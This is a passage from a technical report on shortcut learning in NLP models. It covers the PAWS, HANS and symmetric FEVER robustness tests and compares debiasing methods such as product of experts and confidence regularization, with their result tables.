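Zhang and colleagues tested six models. The bag-of-words model uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, and the BiLSTM processes each sentence in both directions. Both models encode the two sentences separately and then measure how similar the encodings are. ESIM also encodes each sentence with a BiLSTM, but it uses further layers to predict the label from the two encodings. Only Decomposable Attention, DIIN and BERT compare individual words across the two sentences. In the table below, all scores are percentages, and the last four columns refer to the 677 Quora pairs.

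| Model | QQP accuracy | Trained on QQP: accuracy | Trained on QQP: AUC | QQP and PAWS: accuracy | QQP and PAWS: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 37.9 | 57.6 | 52.3 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 26.9 | 66.5 | 48.1 |
| Decomposable Attention | 87.8 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 67.4 | 51.1 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 32.4 | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 35.1 | 85.0 | 83.1 |

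AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. To draw this curve, one sorts the pairs from highest to lowest by the model's probability of "paraphrase" and computes precision and recall at each point in the list. Precision is the share of pairs so far that are paraphrases, and recall is the share of all paraphrases found so far. A perfect ranking gives an area of 100%. In a random ranking, precision stays close to the overall share of paraphrases, and so does the area. Chance is therefore about 30% on the Quora part and 44% on the Wikipedia part, not 50%. Unlike accuracy, the area doesn't depend on the probability threshold for labeling a pair a paraphrase.

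BERT fell from 90.5% on QQP to 33.5% on PAWS, little more than it would have scored by always answering "yes". *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* reports nearly the same drop, from 91.3% to 32.2%. BERT's AUC of 35.1% is also close to chance, which means it hardly ranked the real paraphrases above the other pairs. A stricter cut-off for answering "yes" would therefore not have made it a good classifier.

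Accuracy and AUC can lead to different conclusions. Before PAWS training, ESIM had the highest accuracy of the six models (38.9%), but its AUC was at chance, so its lead probably came from answering "no" somewhat more often. After PAWS training, ESIM and Decomposable Attention still scored below the 70% accuracy that always answering "no" would give, but their AUC had risen to around 50%, so they had learned something about which pairs were paraphrases.

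With about 12,000 PAWS pairs added to its training data, BERT reached 85.0% on PAWS and stayed at 90.5% on QQP. The first 6,000 pairs raised the AUC of both BERT and DIIN from about 30% to 74%, and it was still rising at 12,000. So BERT could learn the distinction, but QQP had given it too few examples. A much smaller model could learn it too, as DIIN came within about a point of BERT's accuracy with 590,000 parameters, compared with BERT's more than 100 million. Once a model has trained on PAWS pairs, the 677 test pairs are no longer out-of-distribution for it. The 85.0% therefore measures how well BERT learned from pairs made in the same way, and its earlier score of 33.5% is the better guide to what it had learned from ordinary questions.

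Training on PAWS can create a shortcut of its own. Annotators correcting a swapped sentence sometimes turned it back into the original, which produced pairs of identical sentences. Zhang and colleagues removed these pairs from the development and test sets but left them in the training data, where they make up about 8%. Models trained without them gave identical sentences low similarity scores, apparently because they had reversed the original shortcut and learned that sentences with very high overlap are not paraphrases.

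On the Wikipedia part, models trained on its own training pairs did better. BERT reached 90.4% accuracy and an AUC of 93.7%, and DIIN reached 88.6% and 91.1%. The bag-of-words model scored 55.8%, exactly the share of non-paraphrases, and Decomposable Attention scored 57.1%. Both models get little or no information about word order. When Zhang and colleagues gave Decomposable Attention word representations from a BiLSTM, which depend on the surrounding words, its accuracy rose to 68.6%. With pretraining on the 656,000 unjudged pairs, it reached 88.8%, while the version without the BiLSTM gained nothing from the same pairs. These comparisons are good evidence that a model can't do well on PAWS by looking at words without their order.

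### Transfer between Quora and Wikipedia

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training DIIN on PAWS pairs from one domain improves its performance in the other. The table gives AUC in percent.

| Training data | QQP | PAWS, Quora part | PAWS, Wikipedia part |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 95.2 | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| QQP + Quora part | 95.3 | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| QQP + Wikipedia part | 95.3 | 58.5 | 92.9 |
| QQP + Wikipedia part + its swapped-only pairs | 95.3 | 70.6 | 93.5 |
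| QQP + both parts | 95.1 | 87.0 | 93.4 |
| QQP + both parts + swapped-only pairs | 95.3 | 89.9 | 93.8 |

Training on Quora pairs raised the AUC on Wikipedia pairs from 46.0%, which is about chance, to 70.5%. Training on Wikipedia pairs raised the AUC on Quora pairs from 32.4% to 58.5%. The model therefore learned something that applies to both questions and encyclopedia sentences, but in each case it still did about 20 points worse than a model trained on pairs from the same domain.

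Some of the transfer may come from how Zhang and colleagues made the pairs. The same beam search, using the same language model, generated sentences in both parts, and a network may learn to recognize its typical swaps. Results with the swapped-only pairs suggest this. Adding them to the Wikipedia training data raised the AUC by 12.1 points on the Quora part, which also consists of swapped pairs, but by only 0.6 points on the Wikipedia part. However, the score on the Wikipedia part was already high, and 30,000 more training pairs might have helped on the Quora part whatever their origin. Transfer between the two parts is weaker evidence than transfer to human-written paraphrases would be.

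### Phrases that give away the label

In HANS and PAWS, the shortcut lies in the relation between the two texts. In FEVER, Schuster and colleagues found a shortcut in the claim alone, which allowed their claim-only BERT to score 61.7%. Evidence added surprisingly little. The leading system in the FEVER competition, a neural semantic matching network (NSMN), scored 69.7% on the same examples with evidence. Decomposable Attention scored only 52.1% with evidence, which was lower than BERT's score without it.

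To find the phrases responsible, one could rank them by *p*(*l* | *w*), the share of a phrase's occurrences that have label *l*. The trouble is that a phrase that occurs only once, in a refuted claim, would then have a perfect score of 1. Schuster and colleagues used local mutual information instead, which also takes frequency into account:

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) · log( *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*) ).

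The logarithm is large if the label is much more common with the phrase than overall. The factor *p*(*w*, *l*) is the share of all phrase occurrences that are *w* in a text with label *l*. It keeps the product near zero for rare phrases.

For "did not" and the label "refutes", *p*(*l* | *w*) is 0.83. About 20.5% of the training claims have that label, which gives an approximate value for *p*(*l*). The natural logarithm of 0.83/0.205 is 1.40. Schuster and colleagues report an LMI of 0.001478, so *p*(*w*, *l*) must be about 0.00106, and

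LMI("did not", refutes) ≈ 0.00106 × 1.40 ≈ 0.00148.

About one in every 950 two-word sequences in the training claims is "did not" in a refuted claim. The table lists other phrases that rank high for the "refutes" label.

| Phrase | LMI, in millionths | Refuted, training claims | Refuted, development claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 721 | 90% | 96% |
| failed to | 613 | 88% | 96% |
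| to be | 438 | 50% | 65% |
| unable to | 369 | 88% | 95% |

"Yet to" is a more reliable sign of a refuted claim than "did not", but it ranks lower because it is only about half as common in such claims. "To be" is a weak sign and is on the list only because it is so frequent. The cues for supported claims carry over less well to the development set, where "person who" goes with "supports" only 61% of the time, compared with 90% in training. Schuster and colleagues estimate that phrases like these could be enough to identify about a third of the refuted claims, a third of the supported ones and a sixth of those without enough evidence.

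### Groups of four

Schuster and colleagues built a test on which such phrases are useless. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER and wrote a second claim and second piece of evidence by hand. The new pair has the same label as the original but states a contrary fact, and each claim must get the opposite label when matched with the other pair's evidence.

One original claim is "Tim Roth is an English actor". The evidence is a sentence from Wikipedia that calls Roth an English actor and director, so the label is "supports". For the new pair, they changed "English" to "American" in both texts. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs:

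| | Evidence: Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Roth is an American actor and director |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor** | supports | refutes |
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor** | refutes | supports |

Every row and every column contains one "supports" and one "refutes". A model that uses only the claim has to give the same answer for both pairs in a row, so it gets at most one of them right. Likewise, a model that uses only the evidence gets at most one pair right in each column. A model that has learned that Tim Roth is English but ignores the evidence would label the first claim "supports" both times and the second "refutes" both times, so it would get two of the four pairs right.

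General knowledge can still be useful, as Schuster and colleagues intended. In another group, the claim is that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba for life, and the new evidence is that he was born in Havana and never left the country. A model has to know that Havana is in Cuba to see that the evidence supports the claim.

In some groups, a phrase that usually signals a refuted claim appears in a supported one. For example, the original claim is "Aristotle spent time in Athens". The new claim is "Aristotle did not visit Athens", and the new evidence says that he never went there. A model that has learned to reject claims with "did not" gets the new pair wrong.

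### Size, checks and first results

The set has 956 pairs in 239 groups. Of the original pairs, 99 were labeled "supports" and 140 "refutes". Schuster and colleagues drew them at random from the pairs that NSMN classified correctly, because they wanted to measure how much worse models do on the new pairs than on the originals. The originals are therefore easier than FEVER as a whole, at least for NSMN. The set has no pairs labeled "not enough info", since these are easy to generate. Each pair has only one sentence of evidence, whereas 16.82% of FEVER claims need more than one, according to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020).

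Two people labeled 285 of the pairs without seeing the official labels, choosing among all three possible labels. They agreed with the official label 94% of the time and reported typos or small grammatical errors in 2% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.88. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, and (0.94 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.88. Model scores much above 94% would be hard to interpret, since people disagreed with the official label in the other 6% of cases.

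Schuster and colleagues compared accuracy on the generated pairs with accuracy on the supported and refuted pairs in FEVER's development set:

| Model | FEVER development set | Generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

All three lose more than 20 points. On the page that hosts the data, *Symmetric evaluation set based on the FEVER (fact verification) dataset*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues report that five more runs of BERT averaged 57.46%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Along with the test set, they published a debiasing method that gives some training claims more weight than others.

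These scores are slightly above 50%, which may be the wrong baseline because the generated pairs leave out the 239 originals. In the data files, each group has three new pairs, and if the published scores cover all three, the symmetry is broken. Without the original pair in the Tim Roth group, the claim that Roth is English occurs only with evidence that refutes it. A model that uses only the claim, and would have labeled the original correctly, gets that pair wrong and one of the other two right, so it scores 33%. A model that gives the opposite labels scores 67%. Always choosing "supports" scores 53%, because 379 of the 717 new pairs have that label. On this reading, BERT's 58.3% is well above the 33% that the first model would get, so the evidence must have influenced many of its answers.

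Scores can fall below 50%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports 43.1% for TinyBERT, a much smaller version of BERT, and 55.1% for BERT itself. A model can lose points by relying on the claim alone, and also by answering "not enough info", a label that FEVER-trained models have learned but that is never correct on the symmetric set.

### The second version

Schuster and colleagues later released a version with new cases, split into 708 development pairs and 712 test pairs so that researchers can tune a method without using the test pairs. Scores on this version are higher. *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same BERT models scored 58.3% on the first version and 65.3% on the second.

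The second version is probably easier because it contains the original pairs. Both 708 and 712 are multiples of four, which suggests complete groups of four, and 712 is not a multiple of three. If BERT gets 58.34% of the three new pairs in each group right, and 86.10% of the originals, as it does on FEVER's development set, the average is (3 × 58.34 + 86.10)/4 = 65.3%, almost exactly the measured score. The new cases may also differ in difficulty, however. A seven-point gain from one paper to another can therefore result from their using different versions.

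Baselines vary even within the second version. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* reports 74.8% for ordinary BERT on the test half, more than nine points above the figure from Zhao and colleagues. Differences in training may explain this. For example, FEVER has no evidence for claims labeled "not enough info", so researchers have to choose sentences themselves, and their methods differ. The safest comparison is between a debiased model and a baseline from the same paper.

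*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* also uses the development half as training data. Continued training on those 708 pairs raised BERT's score on the test half from 74.8% to 87.1%, but lowered its FEVER score from 86.9% to 78.8%. Mixing the same pairs into the FEVER training data left the FEVER score unchanged and raised the symmetric score only to 79.2%. As with PAWS, a model can learn a lot from a modest number of pairs built like the test pairs.

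### Three ways to disarm a shortcut

| | HANS | PAWS, Quora part | Symmetric FEVER, full groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Word overlap | Word overlap | Giveaway phrases in the claim |
| What the design does | Keeps overlap at 100% | Keeps overlap at or near 100% | Gives each text once with each label |
| Share of negative labels | 50% | About 70% | 50% |
| Score for following the shortcut | 50% | About 30% | 50% |
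| Score for always choosing the negative label | 50% | About 70% | 50% |
| Source of the sentences | 30 templates | Quora questions with words swapped | FEVER pairs and handwritten variants |
| Source of the labels | Templates | Five judges per pair | The writers, with a check on 30% |

HANS and PAWS hold the shortcut feature fixed, or nearly so, and vary the label. McCoy and colleagues contrast this with an earlier test that lowered the overlap but kept the label, by adding the words "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses. Such a test can detect a model that rejects entailed hypotheses because of unfamiliar words, which none of the three sets in the table can do.

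PAWS contains unequal numbers of paraphrases and non-paraphrases, so a model can gain about 40 points on the Quora part by switching from always answering "yes" to always answering "no", without getting any better at telling them apart. The same switch gains nothing on HANS or symmetric FEVER.

Symmetric FEVER balances its labels exactly, both overall and for each claim and piece of evidence, but it does not control how the claim and evidence relate. In ordinary FEVER data, the proportion of a claim's words that appear in the evidence is a clue to the label. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) reports that claims share 69% of their words with evidence that supports them, 59% with evidence that refutes them, and 54% with evidence that does not settle them. A model can therefore learn to accept a claim whenever most of its words appear in the evidence. That rule works for every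 pair in the Tim Roth group, because "English" or "American" appears in both texts of each supported pair, while each refuted pair has one word left unmatched.

Schuster and colleagues print five groups, including this one. The table below helps check whether matching words would solve many of the other four. It shows how many of the words in each claim occur in exactly the same form in the supporting evidence and in the refuting evidence. The counts are original to this report, not published results.

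| Claim | Supporting evidence | Refuting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Telemundo is a English-language television network. | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Telemundo is a Spanish-language television network. | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Aristotle spent time in Athens. | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
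| Aristotle did not visit Athens. | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life. | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Stanley Williams moved from Cuba to California when he was 15 years old. | 2 of 13 | 3 of 13 |

The supporting evidence shares more words with the claim in five of the ten cases, the refuting evidence shares more in two, and they tie in three. A model receives only one pair at a time, so it would need a fixed cut-off to use this overlap. Answering "supports" when more than three quarters of the claim's words match gives the right label for 14 of the 20 pairs, or 70%. Schuster and colleagues picked these groups as illustrations, and the cut-off is the one that fits them best, so the 70% is not an estimate for the whole set.

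Word matching succeeds where the writers exchanged a single word in both texts, but fails where they rephrased or used a negation. In the single-word groups, a model that counted matching words instead of relying on phrases in the claim could get all four pairs right. The more of the 239 groups are of this kind, the more word matching could contribute to a score on symmetric FEVER.

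## The view that higher scores show less reliance on shortcuts

Researchers who propose a debiasing method usually take a higher score on HANS or symmetric FEVER to mean that their model relies less on the shortcut. A model that uses only the shortcut can't correctly label more than half the pairs in HANS or in the full groups of symmetric FEVER, so it has to use something else to do better. It could learn to do so from pairs built like those in the test, but a debiased model trains on the same MNLI or FEVER pairs as an ordinary one. If two copies of BERT see the same pairs, and the copy trained to discount overlap scores eight points higher on HANS, the natural explanation is that it uses overlap less.

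Experiments with planted shortcuts support this reasoning. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) put one of three tokens in front of every MNLI hypothesis, so that the token matched the label in 80% of the training pairs. On test pairs with random tokens, an ordinary model got 69.4% right. A model trained with random tokens, and so with no planted shortcut to learn, got 78.9%. Product of experts, a debiasing method, reached 76.3% with the same training data as the ordinary model, closing about 70% of the gap. In this experiment, the higher score came from relying less on the planted token. This is harder to establish for natural shortcuts, because nobody has a version of MNLI without them for comparison.

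### Changing the weight of training examples

The simplest debiasing methods change how much each training example counts. Schuster and colleagues published one together with symmetric FEVER. They give each claim *i* an extra weight α*ᵢ*, which can't be negative, so that the claim counts 1 + α*ᵢ* times. For a phrase *w* and a label *l*, let

*r*(*w*, *l*) = (total weight of claims with *w* and label *l*) / (total weight of claims with *w*).

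If all the extra weights are zero, this is the ordinary share *p*(*l* | *w*). Before training the model, they look for the weights that minimise

Σ*_w_* max*ₗ* *r*(*w*, *l*) + λ‖α‖₂.

The first term is smallest when every phrase occurs equally often with each of the three labels. The second term keeps the extra weights from growing too large. In the reweighted data, "did not" has the label "refutes" 35% of the time instead of 83%.

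Of 100 claims with "did not", 83 are refuted. To bring the refuted share down to a third while those 83 keep a weight of 1, the other 17 need a total weight of 166, or almost ten each. The model then learns what "did not" means largely from a few counterexamples.

Other methods get their weights from a bias-only model, a weak classifier that sees only the shortcut features. For HANS, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five features, including whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, whether all its words occur in the premise, and what share of them do. Their reweighting method gives each training example the weight 1 − *b*(*y*), where *b*(*y*) is the probability that this classifier gives to the correct label *y*. An example therefore counts for little if the classifier confidently predicts the correct label from the shortcut features.

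Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, made this adjustable. If *p*(*k*) is the main model's probability for label *k*, their debiased focal loss for one example is

−(1 − *b*(*y*))ᵞ log *p*(*y*).

This is the ordinary loss when γ = 0 and the reweighting method of Clark and colleagues when γ = 1. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used γ = 2 by default, which reduces the influence of easy examples further.

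### Product of experts

In 2019 three groups separately proposed training the main model in combination with the bias-only model. Besides Clark and colleagues and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, they were He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. In a product of experts, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

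*q*(*k*) = *b*(*k*) *p*(*k*) / Σ*ⱼ* *b*(*j*) *p*(*j*).

Training minimises −log *q*(*y*), the loss of the combined prediction, but updates only the main model's parameters. The researchers discard the bias-only model for testing.

Suppose every word of a hypothesis also occurs in its premise. The bias-only model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. Early in training, the main model gives each label a probability of 1/3, so the combined probabilities are the same as the bias-only model's. If the correct label is "entailment", the loss is −log 0.9 = 0.105, whereas in ordinary training it would be −log(1/3) = 1.099. If the correct label is "neutral", the loss is −log 0.05, or about 3.0.

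The table compares this with the other methods. "Push" is how fast the loss falls as the main model's score for the correct label rises, so it measures how strongly the example affects training.

| Method | Loss, shortcut right | Loss, shortcut wrong | Push, shortcut right | Push, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Reweighting by 1 − *b*(*y*) | 0.110 | 1.044 | 0.067 | 0.633 |
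| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.011 | 0.991 | 0.007 | 0.602 |
| Product of experts | 0.105 | 2.996 | 0.100 | 0.950 |

The first two debiasing methods in the table only reduce the influence of examples, and they reduce it most where the shortcut gives the right answer. Product of experts also increases the counterexample's influence by more than 40% compared with ordinary training.

It also changes what the main model should learn. Imagine that 90% of the full-overlap pairs in the training data are entailed, that the rest are evenly split between the other two labels, and that the main model can't tell which are which. Ordinary training teaches it to give "entailment" 0.9. In the product, the bias-only model already supplies that 0.9, so the main model does best by giving all three labels the same probability. It has to learn only what overlap doesn't reveal, which He and colleagues call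 fitting the residual. They also split the loss into three parts:

−log *q*(*y*) = −log *p*(*y*) + log Σ*ₖ* *b*(*k*) *p*(*k*) − log *b*(*y*).

The first part is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty that grows when both models assign high probability to the same label. The third doesn't depend on the main model.

Clark and colleagues justify the product with probability theory. Let *x*ₛ be the shortcut features of an example *x* and *x*ᵣ everything else about it. If the two are independent once the label is known, Bayes' rule gives

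*P*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *P*(*y* | *x*ᵣ) · *P*(*y* | *x*ₛ) / *P*(*y*).

On MNLI the labels are about equally common, so *P*(*y*) makes no difference. The bias-only model estimates *P*(*y* | *x*ₛ) and the product estimates *P*(*y* | *x*), so the main model estimates *P*(*y* | *x*ᵣ), the best judgment one can make without the shortcut.

This kind of method needs some counterexamples to the shortcut. He et al. point out that if the bias-only model solves every training example perfectly, the main model gets no gradient and learns nothing. MNLI has only 261 full-overlap pairs on which the shortcut fails, so the method relies heavily on them and on the many pairs with partial overlap.

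### When the independence assumption fails

Clark and colleagues tested a case where the shortcut and the rest of the example aren't independent. They again put a token in front of each hypothesis, and added a second token at the end to indicate whether the first was reliable. In 80% of the pairs the first token matched the label nine times out of ten, and in the other 20% it was random. The bias-only model saw only the first token.

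In the unreliable pairs, a main model that did not use the first token would assign an average probability of 33% to the label that token indicates. The main model trained with the product of experts assigned it only 22.5%. It had learned to lower this probability when the second token showed that the bias-only model would be wrong, which offset the bias-only model's error. Once the bias-only model was removed, this adjustment was itself an error, and the main model was still using the shortcut, now as evidence against the label that the first token indicates.

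Their solution, the learned-mixin, lets the main model decide how much to trust the bias-only model on each example:

*q* = softmax(log *p* + *g*(*x*) log *b*), where *g*(*x*) = log(1 + exp(**w** · **h**)).

Here **h** is the main model's last hidden layer and **w** is a vector of learned weights. The formula keeps *g*(*x*) positive, so the combination can't reverse the shortcut. In the experiment, *g*(*x*) was practically zero on the unreliable pairs and averaged 1.91 on the rest. Test accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for the plain product.

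The method also fails if the main model sets *g*(*x*) to zero everywhere and learns the shortcut itself. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty on the entropy of softmax(*g*(*x*) log *b*), which is highest when the bias-only model has no influence. They chose the strength of the penalty by looking at results on the test set.

Reweighting has a different weakness. In another version of the experiment, the first token matched the label only 3% of the time, so that token effectively ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, which made the weights nearly equal. Reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%, while product of experts raised it to 77.3%.

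### Confidence regularization

Both approaches leave the model with little to learn from examples that the shortcut solves. Utama and colleagues wanted to keep these examples useful. In their method, confidence regularization, they first train an ordinary BERT model as a "teacher". They then train a second BERT model to reproduce the teacher's probabilities instead of the bare labels, after making the teacher less confident wherever the shortcut works. If *t*(*k*) is the teacher's probability for label *k*, and β = *b*(*y*) is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, the new target is

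*s*(*k*) = *t*(*k*)¹⁻ᵝ / Σ*ⱼ* *t*(*j*)¹⁻ᵝ,

and the loss is −Σ*ₖ* *s*(*k*) log *p*(*k*).

Suppose the teacher gives the correct label 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. If β is 0.9, the targets become 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28. If β is 0.05, the target for the correct label falls only to 0.97. The model still learns which label is correct for the easy pair, but it learns to predict it with less confidence.

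This works less well when the shortcut gives the right answer for most of the training data. On QQP, a bias-only model that used overlap correctly classified almost 80% of the training pairs. It gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the pairs, compared with 12% on MNLI. Most of the QQP targets were therefore close to uniform, and accuracy on the duplicate questions in QQP's development set fell from 88.4% to 85.0%.

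### Methods that need no prior knowledge of the shortcut

One objection is that the bias-only models for HANS were designed with knowledge of the test. Two of the features Clark and colleagues chose correspond directly to the overlap and subsequence shortcuts that HANS tests, although the main model is not trained on any HANS pairs. Several later methods avoid relying on such knowledge by finding the easy examples automatically.

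Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, relied on the observation that networks learn shortcuts first. They added a token that usually indicated the correct label to 30% of the MNLI training pairs. Early in training, BERT got all test pairs with a correct token right and almost all with a misleading token wrong. They therefore replaced the bias-only model with a copy of BERT trained for three epochs on only 2,000 MNLI pairs, and used its predictions in reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization.

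Ten such copies learned similar things, apart from one rare run that failed to learn at all. They correctly labeled 79 to 85% of the MNLI development pairs that a simple overlap model got right, and 56 to 59% of those it got wrong. They showed a similar gap for cues in the hypothesis, so they must have learned at least two known shortcuts without anyone specifying them.

*Learning from others' mistakes* uses a small network as its weak learner instead of a short training run. The network, TinyBERT, has 4 million parameters and gets 67% on MNLI after training on the full training set. The researchers examined 1,000 training pairs on which it was confident and wrong. In 43% of them, it had answered "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation, and in another 43%, it had answered "entailment" and the sentences shared many words. These are the two best-known shortcuts in MNLI, and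 the researchers then used a product of experts to train BERT to correct for them.

A third approach needs no change to the loss. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* calls an example forgettable if a model gets it right at some point in training and wrong later, or never gets it right. For a simple bag-of-words model, 63,390 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs were forgettable. In the whole training set, 31.5% of contradictions contain a word such as "not" in the hypothesis, compared with 10.4% of other pairs. Among the forgettable examples, 9.9% of contradictions and 11.5% of other pairs do, so these words no longer predict contradiction. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI and then on the forgettable examples only.

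### Gains on HANS and symmetric FEVER

The next table compares each method with the ordinary fine-tuning result from the same paper, both on the smaller BERT. All scores are accuracies in percent.

| Method | Source | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 |
| Product of experts | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
| Learned-mixin | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 84.3 | 62.4 → 64.0 |
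| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 84.0 | 62.4 → 66.2 |
| Product of experts | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.5 → 84.2 | 61.9 → 66.3 |
| Debiased focal loss | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.5 → 84.0 | 61.9 → 69.3 |
| Product of experts | Utama and colleagues | 84.6 → 83.0 | 61.1 → 69.2 |
| Confidence regularization | Utama and colleagues | 84.6 → 84.7 | 61.1 → 69.1 |
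| Product of experts, early-training model | Utama and colleagues | 84.5 → 80.7 | 61.5 → 68.5 |
| Product of experts, weak learner | *Learning from others' mistakes* | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 |
| Second round on forgettable examples | *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* | 84.4 → 83.1 | 62.9 → 70.5 |

Every method except the plain learned-mixin gained between 4 and 8 points. The methods that detect the shortcut automatically did about as well as those whose designers knew it, which answers the objection about prior knowledge, but they tended to lose more accuracy on MNLI. The table leaves out the results from He and colleagues because they report F1 scores for each label on HANS instead of accuracy. In their experiments, BERT's scores rose on all three parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to between 81.7% and 84.3%, depending on the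 bias-only model.

On symmetric FEVER the results are more mixed:

| Method | Source | FEVER | Symmetric, first version | Symmetric, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase reweighting | Schuster and colleagues | 86.2 → 84.6 | 58.3 → 61.6 | |
| Product of experts | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 86.0 → 86.5 | 56.5 → 66.3 | |
| Debiased focal loss | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 86.0 → 83.1 | 56.5 → 64.0 | |
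| Product of experts | Utama and colleagues | 85.8 → 83.3 | 57.9 → 61.7 | 64.4 → 65.5 |
| Learned-mixin | Utama and colleagues | 85.8 → 83.1 | 57.9 → 60.4 | 64.4 → 64.9 |
| Confidence regularization | Utama and colleagues | 85.8 → 86.4 | 57.9 → 60.5 | 64.4 → 66.2 |
| Product of experts, weak learner | *Learning from others' mistakes* | 85.6 → 82.0 | 55.1 → 60.0 | |
| Second round on forgettable examples | *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* | 86.1 → 87.1 | 57.7 → 61.0 | 64.7 → 67.0 |

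Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report the largest gain, nearly 10 points, using product of experts. Utama and colleagues gained less than 4 points with the same method on the same version. It is also unclear whether the FEVER score rose in the first study, because *Learning from others' mistakes* cites the result as 84.46% instead of 86.46%.

Stronger pretrained models scored higher both before and after debiasing. For the large version of XLNet, another pretrained model from 2019, debiasing with the forgettable examples raised HANS accuracy from 76.1% to 83.1% and symmetric FEVER accuracy from 68.8% to 75.3%.

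In *CausalAPM*, Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the shortcut from the rest of what a model represents. They compressed BERT's representation of a sentence pair to 64 numbers and reserved 4 of them for surface information. They trained these 4 to predict how many words the sentences share, and trained the other 60 to contain as little information as possible about the 4. The final prediction gives the surface part a small weight. With the smaller BERT, the method raised accuracy from 61.1% to 71.1% on HANS and from 63.1% to 71.6% on the second version of symmetric FEVER. MNLI accuracy barely changed (84.3% to 84.2%), and FEVER accuracy rose from 85.4% to 87.8%. Earlier methods had done almost as well on HANS. MoCaD, the best of those in the comparison, had reached 70.7%, and forgettable examples had produced 70.5% with the same model.

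### Whether debiasing causes the gain

These scores support the view only if the gains come from reduced reliance on the shortcut, not from a side effect of the training. Extra training alone does not explain the gain from forgettable examples. BERT scored 70.5% on HANS after a second round of training on those examples, but 63.6% after a second round on 63,390 random MNLI pairs.

Part of the gain from confidence regularization is a side effect of training on the teacher's probabilities. Utama and colleagues also trained a model on these probabilities without adjusting them for the shortcut. Its HANS score rose from 61.1% to 64.4%, which is 3.3 of the 8.0 points that the full method gained, although nothing in its training targeted overlap.

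Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured how closely each model's loss on individual examples followed the bias-only model's loss. The correlation was lower for debiased models than for ordinary ones. On HANS it was lowest with debiased focal loss, which also had the best score, and on MNLI it was lower with product of experts, which did better on the "hard" pairs. One would expect this pattern if the gains came from relying less on the shortcut. It isn't independent proof, because the training penalises agreement with the bias-only model, and a model's predictions can also differ from the bias-only model's because it answers "not entailed" more often.

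### Why accuracy on MNLI falls

He et al. expected some loss of accuracy on MNLI for two reasons. Their method trains a model for data in which the shortcut no longer works, but the shortcut still works on MNLI's own test pairs. The model also learns less from the examples that the bias-only model solves, as if it had a smaller training set. Clark et al. saw the second problem too, and thought an ideal method would make the model solve those examples without the shortcut.

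Utama and colleagues found that product of experts lost accuracy largely on these easy examples. When they added the bias-only model back at test time, MNLI accuracy returned to that of ordinary BERT, but the HANS score fell to its original level.

Suppose the debiased model gives a full-overlap pair probabilities of 0.3 for "entailment", 0.5 for "neutral" and 0.2 for "contradiction", so it answers "neutral". The bias-only model gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.27, 0.025 and 0.01, and after rescaling, "entailment" has a probability of 0.89. For such pairs, the combination answers "entailment" unless the debiased model is very sure of another label. "Entailment" is correct for about nine in ten full-overlap pairs in MNLI but only half of those in HANS. Training fitted the combination to MNLI, so it should do well there. The debiased model alone lacks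 what the bias-only model contributed to the answer.

### A warning or the expected price

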